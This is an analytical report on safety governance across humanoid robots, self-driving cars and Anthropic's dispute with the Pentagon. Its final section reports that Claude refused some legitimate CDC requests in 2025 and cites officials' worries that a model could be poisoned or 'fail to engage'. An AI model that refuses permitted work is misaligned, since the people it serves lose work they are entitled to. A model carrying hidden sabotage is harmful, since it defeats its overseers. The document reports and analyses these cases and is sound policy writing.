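In July 2025, Gruendel measured how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces twenty times higher than the pain threshold. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

A robot can be fit for use even if it is strong enough to kill a person. Many factory robots are that strong, and because the danger comes from people standing nearby, factories keep them away with fences or sensors. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) reports Gruendel's allegation that employees stood close to the humanoid robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. The figure of twenty times the pain threshold is hard to interpret without the test conditions, because the threshold also depends on the part of the body, the shape of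 the object that hits it and how long the contact lasts.

He also describes two near misses. A malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. Another robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Gruendel says Figure had no system for tracking such events. If so, management could not have known whether they were becoming more common.

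Gruendel says that he told Adcock the robot could cause "severe permanent injury", got no answer, and then asked Edelberg to move employees away from the robots immediately. He pushed for a certified emergency stop, which the company at first supported but later largely abandoned. He also says the company removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Figure fired him on 2 September. Five weeks earlier, it had given him a raise of $10,000 a year and a review praising his "continued growth and impact". He says the company attributed the dismissal to a change in business direction. Its spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had fired him for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court.

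The raise and the two different explanations help Gruendel's case but do not settle it. Managers sometimes give a vague reason to spare an employee's feelings, and a good review in July does not rule out a real dispute about his work in August. Figure might also point to his LinkedIn post of 30 June, in which he praised the company's "safety-forward approach". But that post was about the robot's battery, and few people criticise their employer in public.

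Gruendel is seeking lost wages, other compensation and punitive damages for retaliation and wrongful termination, and he wants a jury trial. His allegations seem to be untested in court, since neither side appears to have announced a ruling or a settlement. Press coverage of the case mentions no counterclaim by Figure.

### The missing safety standards

Gruendel's job was harder because he could not show that the robot failed a recognised safety standard. In 2025, no published international standard dealt specifically with the main hazards of legged robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, explained the problem when it proposed a new standard. The table lists its reasons and the scope of the draft that followed.

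| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Machines that must actively keep their balance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance | Homes and other non-industrial settings |

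An emergency stop is much more complicated for a robot that has to balance. The stop button on an arm bolted to the floor can cut power to the motors, and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power could make it fall on the person who pressed the button. It could instead sit down before switching off, but that takes time and relies on software that may have caused the emergency. A designer has to decide which failure is worse, and a standard could specify how to test the result.

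Novanta, a supplier in the working group for the new standard, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard will be ready in mid-2028 if work stays on schedule. The June 2026 version was still a committee draft, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Figure forecast that it would have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, so it could sell many of them before the standard exists.

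According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft also does not cover explosive environments, nuclear sites or loads such as molten metal. These are some of the places where replacing a worker with a robot would be most valuable.

The gap in safety standards is wider for home robots. The existing standard for personal care robots may help, but IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when it stands still. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, adds that current standards overlook untrained people and the emotional influence a humanlike machine may have on them. In a home, these people may include toddlers, who can't be relied on to stay out of a robot's reach as trained factory workers can.

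Following a standard is usually voluntary, although laws such as the EU Machinery Regulation can make it a convenient way to prove that a machine is safe. Even a voluntary standard would have helped Gruendel. Adcock could dismiss one engineer's opinion about how much force was acceptable, but he would have found it harder to explain to a factory that wanted to buy the robot why it had failed a test against a published limit.

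### A promise among rivals and a safety engineer without a veto

Gruendel could measure a robot's punch and inspect the dented refrigerator, but signatories of the open letter, such as Boston Dynamics, can't easily know what a buyer in another country bolts onto a robot. However, the public learned of his findings only after he had lost his job, whereas a journalist can check part of the weapons pledge by recognising a logo in a military video.

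Neither the signatories nor Gruendel could force anyone to comply. If Unitree broke its promise, the other companies could criticise it but not stop its sales. By Gruendel's account, he could not stop a test or delay a product without the support of Adcock and Edelberg, and they could remove him. The pledge was more durable in one respect, since no single company could cancel it for the others.

Gruendel has a legal remedy that the signatories lack. His lawyer, Robert Ottinger, told CNBC that the case may be one of the first whistleblower cases about humanoid robot safety. If Gruendel wins, other robot makers may hesitate before firing a safety engineer who complains. But the company could pay him damages without changing the robot, and a verdict could come long after customers have bought it.

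Figure could have given its safety engineer the right to halt tests near people and required the directors' consent to dismiss him. He would still have depended on the directors, who also want the company to succeed, but Adcock could not have ended the argument alone. If the investors valued the safety plan as much as Gruendel says, they could also have withheld part of their money until Figure installed a certified emergency stop.

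## Self-driving cars at Uber and Cruise

The near misses that Gruendel describes at Figure injured nobody. Self-driving cars also put strangers at risk. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) from Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Uber and GM later stopped developing robotaxis. Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now provides more than half a million rides a week.

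### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system. On the night of 18 March, the car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat, when a woman began pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's data. This table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

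| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
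| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the steering wheel |

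The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her early enough, but the software never recognized that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. So for about four seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

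A car that ignores stationary objects beside the road gives a smoother ride because it doesn't brake for every bin or signpost. But the software could have kept an object's earlier positions regardless of how it classified the object, and Uber made that change after the crash. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

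### Smooth driving against caution

The one-second delay was a more deliberate trade-off. Uber's system declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or a very abrupt increase in braking. It then held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, which was reasonable because a car that brakes for a false alarm can be hit from behind. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's self-driving cars 25 times in 18 months, though the NTSB does not say how many of those cars had braked suddenly.

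At 43 mph, a car travels about 63 feet during a one-second delay. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began, so she had to notice the danger herself.

After the delay, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though a slower impact might have saved the pedestrian's life. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its permitted maximum, but it had only 1.2 seconds left, so removing the delay alone would not have let it reach that maximum.

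Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. With Volvo's system on, the car would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

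Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had both braking systems working together by December 2018, nine months after the crash, so keeping Volvo's braking system on would mainly have required engineering time.

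### One operator and no safety manager

With so little automatic braking, Uber relied on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

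Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make the recording easier, so that it could run more test cars. This left nobody else in the car to see what the operator was doing, and an operator is probably less likely to watch television next to a colleague.

Uber could also have caught her through the camera that faced each operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. In the eleven months to February 2018, their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the rest, so it knew that some operators used their phones and could have guessed that it was missing others. People tend to pay less attention to a machine the less often it fails, which is also why Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous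 commands they saw.

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but hardly any of them had the job of raising safety objections. The unit had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled safety as an extra duty, so the person responsible for running the test cars also judged whether they were safe to run. Uber also did not enforce its own drug-testing policy after the crash.

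Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. Uber had saved wages by using one operator per car, but when it resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a safety department separate from the developers and let any employee ask for testing to stop. In late 2019 it was still limiting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

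Uber also set up an outside Self-Driving Safety and Responsibility Advisory Board. Like Axon's board, it could advise but had no veto. The new safety department was probably more useful, because its staff worked alongside the engineers every day. Uber expected to finish a full safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it handed the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in a deal that included a $400 million investment in Aurora. Uber did this partly because of the crash and partly because it was shedding other loss-making projects during the pandemic.

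### What Cruise told regulators

A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Luu, an engineer who published notes on the later inquiry, writes that the car stopped and then started moving again with her underneath. Cruise says the car was pulling over because it had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

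Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when the car cannot locate an injured person. Cruise could have made its cars stay where they were until a human had checked, but the cars would then have blocked more traffic, and critics were already accusing them of getting in the way of emergency vehicles.

Cruise's first public statements focused on the hit-and-run driver and did not mention that its own car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with regulators, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and nobody from Cruise described it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere,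 and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response to a robotaxi incident involving a pedestrian. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). It concluded that Cruise had not set out to deceive anyone (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise at first believed it had shown California regulators the whole video (Fortune, 2024).

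The inquiry was only partly independent, because Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's, so readers cannot tell from it whether Cruise's owner encouraged caution or haste. The finding about deception also seems lenient in hindsight, because Cruise admitted in a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

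Losing the permit cost Cruise far more than the fine did. A month after the fine, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, having spent more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It might have made the same decision without the crash, but Cruise had lost most of a year in which it could have been earning fares and catching up with Waymo.

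If Cruise had told regulators about the dragging on the first day, it would have received some bad publicity. It might still have lost its permit for a while, because the car's behaviour was dangerous, but the company would have had a better chance of persuading California to reinstate the permit.

### Waymo's slow start

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, six years before Uber founded its self-driving unit. It did not report its first million miles without anyone at the wheel until February 2023, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police (Waymo (2023)). Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, after years of testing. By September 2026, it served 13 metropolitan areas (Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips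 Per Month?*).

Waymo's latest safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same distance.

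These figures come from Waymo itself, but they are better than most company data because Waymo's research has been peer reviewed and it must report crashes to federal authorities. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are rare. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few to conclude much from deaths alone. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so data from old miles may reveal little about today's cars.

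Waymo has had failures too. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to the public, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and Waymo had made changes and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July.

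So even a relatively careful company resumed too early, and a regulator had to stop it. But Waymo responded very differently from Cruise. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's ban did not apply. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

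### Tesla in 2026

Tesla has gone further with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel and began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is now reviewing how Tesla certified the Cybercab (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*). In October, it also opened a probe into claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. The probe is based on a petition containing a handful of reports and videos.

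Tesla has been more careful about where its robotaxis drive, keeping them off highways and mostly on slow streets. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that Tesla claims no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. Waymo's cars drive more miles than that in an average week.

A fleet with Waymo's crash rate would have about two crashes with injuries in 3.11 million miles, and about a one-in-eight chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore consistent with being as safe as Waymo or somewhat less safe. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have had about twelve such crashes over the same distance, but that comparison favors Tesla because slow streets are safer. Tesla's figure also excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

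Human control has not always prevented crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* describes five minor collisions that happened after a remote employee took over a Tesla robotaxi. Tesla does not disclose how often employees take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a takeover is followed by a crash. Waymo says its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it.

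### Does caution win in the long run?

Three companies are far too few to show that Uber and Cruise failed because they were careless and that Waymo succeeded because it was careful, especially as the companies differed in other ways. Waymo started earlier and had a very rich parent company that was willing to wait. It may also have had better engineers, in which case it may have looked cautious because its cars rarely made mistakes.

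Careful companies can also fail. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, had no scandal like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 because its backers no longer wanted to pay for a product that was years from making a profit. Tesla is still expanding. If it has no serious accident, it may show that a company can enter the market late, take more risks with its hardware and still do well.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some precautions would have been worthwhile even for a company that cared only about its own share of the accident costs. Uber saved a little by not keeping a second operator in its test cars, then lost nine months of road tests after an accident. Cruise lost a permit after it didn't tell regulators the whole story about an accident, which was also a far greater loss than anything it gained. The same case cannot be made for every precaution, such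 as testing for another five years.

### When delay costs lives

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road also causes injuries. When Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week, it estimated that it was preventing one crash with serious injuries every eight days. At that rate, a year's delay would lead to about 45 more such crashes.

The size of the benefit depends on what the robotaxis replace. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter. If people would otherwise have driven all those miles, Waymo prevents about 155 crashes with injuries each quarter. But nearly half of its miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If half of all its miles are empty and passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, Waymo replaces only 25 million human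 miles. Human drivers would have had about 94 crashes with injuries over that distance. Waymo has 34 over its full 50 million miles, so it prevents about 60. The true figure is probably between 60 and 155, because taxis with human drivers also travel empty some of the time.

This argument is a problem for anyone who demands near perfection. Reimer thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo meets the standard for serious injuries, where it is about 20 times safer, but not for all injuries, where it is between five and six times safer. Holding Waymo back until it met the standard for both would mean more injuries in the meantime. Reimer may still be realistic about what the public will accept.

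The argument does not excuse Uber. Its car could not recognise a pedestrian crossing the road, and nothing suggests it was safer than an ordinary driver. Uber could claim only that faster testing would bring a safe car sooner, and a serious accident can easily undo that gain. Suppose rushing brings a safer service to the public a year earlier but risks an accident that shuts it down for four years. Even ignoring the people the accident would hurt, rushing saves time on average only if the chance of an accident is below one in four.

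Waymo's record comes from urban roads, so it doesn't show that California's freeway ban will cause deaths. Some passengers may switch to human drivers and get hurt. But the ban protects road workers inside construction closures, and Waymo's averages provide very little evidence about the danger to them.

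## Anthropic's refusal of autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It tried to set these limits by contract because the model it supplied to the Pentagon runs on other people's systems, unlike the cars that Uber and Cruise operated and could restrict directly. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

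Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She had the two sides' private emails, and most of the facts she relied on were undisputed.

### A contract worth up to $200 million

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department adopt AI. In August, it agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, to offer all three branches of government a national security version of Claude called Claude Gov.

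The Pentagon already had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, defence officials gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in force, so they evidently did not consider the limits dangerous at first.

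In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

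The restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken them. It also could not change or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. An analyst can check a model's answer before using it, but a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill someone before anyone can correct the mistake. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing how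 the military ran its operations.

This argument depends on how well models perform, so it could eventually stop holding as they improve. A trial could, for example, compare how often Claude and a trained soldier mistake a civilian for a combatant. The argument also covers only weapons that act without a person's decision, so it doesn't apply to a great deal of other military work.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. An agency might be allowed to look up someone's travel, purchases and public posts separately, but combining such records takes so much work that most people keep some privacy. AI can do that work for millions of people with little effort. Anthropic called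 mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and a more capable model would make this objection stronger.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom someone might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous for the military to use and the second treats it as essential.

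Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to make the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 2 March, Michael signed a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

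### Whether a supplier should constrain a military

The Pentagon's best argument concerns democratic control, since voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not the head of an AI company. If a dozen suppliers each set their own limits, an officer would also have to know which limits applied to which tool. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

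Michael gave two examples of this uncertainty. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have offered exceptions as a concession, but no commander wants to phone a company during an attack. He also said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to stop it.

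Anthropic could reply that declining a sale doesn't give it command of the military, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer also knows of weaknesses in its model that a buyer may learn about only through an accident, so its warning deserves some weight even if the buyer makes the final decision. "All lawful uses" also protects the public less than it seems to, because the government makes the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret, and can rewrite some of the rules itself, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

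How much a supplier's refusal constrains an army depends on whether other companies can supply the same system. If only one company could supply a vital system, its refusal would work like a veto, and there would be a good case for overriding it by law. Anthropic was not in that position. Fortune (2026) reported that, by mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Anthropic may therefore have kept only its own model out of the uses it feared.

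The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company. But Hegseth's announcement would have banned an aircraft maker, for example, from using Claude to answer airline customers' emails, and the argument does little to justify that.

### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The government had never before publicly designated an American company under one of those laws, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the laws differ in wording.

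| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do to a system** | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
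| **Ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### Lin's ruling

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it did not have the access to do this, and the government dropped the claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin pointed out that many technology suppliers could do something similar. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

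The government's stated reasons for distrust included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like the covert sabotage Congress meant § 3252 to address.

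The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

Lin rejected the argument that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

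### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had given an early sign of its view on 8 April, when Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation.

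In September, Judges Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they read the word "manipulate" in the law as not requiring bad intent, so a developer who trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design, even for good reasons. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but they thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

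MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically, but the two judges could both be right. Lin was describing a model that the Pentagon has already installed, which Anthropic cannot change. Anthropic could still train its next model to refuse more tasks.

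The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. They should notice refusals in the situations they test, but they cannot test every situation. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested it was deliberate. The episode shows that safety training can interfere with legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

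At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas was concerned that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns are reasonable, but they also support Anthropic's position that Claude should not control a weapon on its own, and deleting two lines from a contract would not make the model more predictable.

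### How far the courts disagree

The judges disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is because the two laws are worded differently, and Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision. They also disagreed about free speech, which the wording does not explain. Lin thought the government would not have taken these measures over the contract terms alone. Katsas and Rao thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential.

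The judges may have ruled differently partly because they were reviewing different punishments. The designation in the Washington case covers only Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. A disagreement over a military contract is a believable reason for that exclusion, but a much less believable reason for banning Claude at every civilian agency, which was one of the measures Lin reviewed.

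Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Her objection is strong because nearly every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, all of these developers "manipulate" their models, and they are protected from designation mainly by the secretary's judgment about which of them are dangerous.

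On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The case was still open in November, and the two sides do not appear to have settled.

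Accounts differ on what Anthropic refuses to do. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that its terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin had treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had dropped every restriction except the two. Michael may have been describing older terms, or he may read the two restrictions much more broadly than Anthropic does.

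### What the Pentagon's other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Google's agreement followed in April, with its loosely worded "should not" clause.

In July, OpenAI described firmer limits, saying its Pentagon contracts did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits cover at least as much as Anthropic had asked for.

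If OpenAI's summary is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding. That would support Lin's view that the government mainly objected to Anthropic's public criticism. But the contracts may contain qualifications that OpenAI's summary leaves out. For example, a clause that forbids autonomous weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control would restrict the Pentagon barely more than a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

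A group of employees at OpenAI and Google, which took Anthropic's place, filed in their personal capacities a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

### The bill for Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July 2026, so the agreement was about 1% of revenue at the earlier rate and less than 0.2% at the later one. The revenue figures are unaudited full-year estimates based on a shorter recent period, but even if they were far too high, the agreement would still be a small part of the total.

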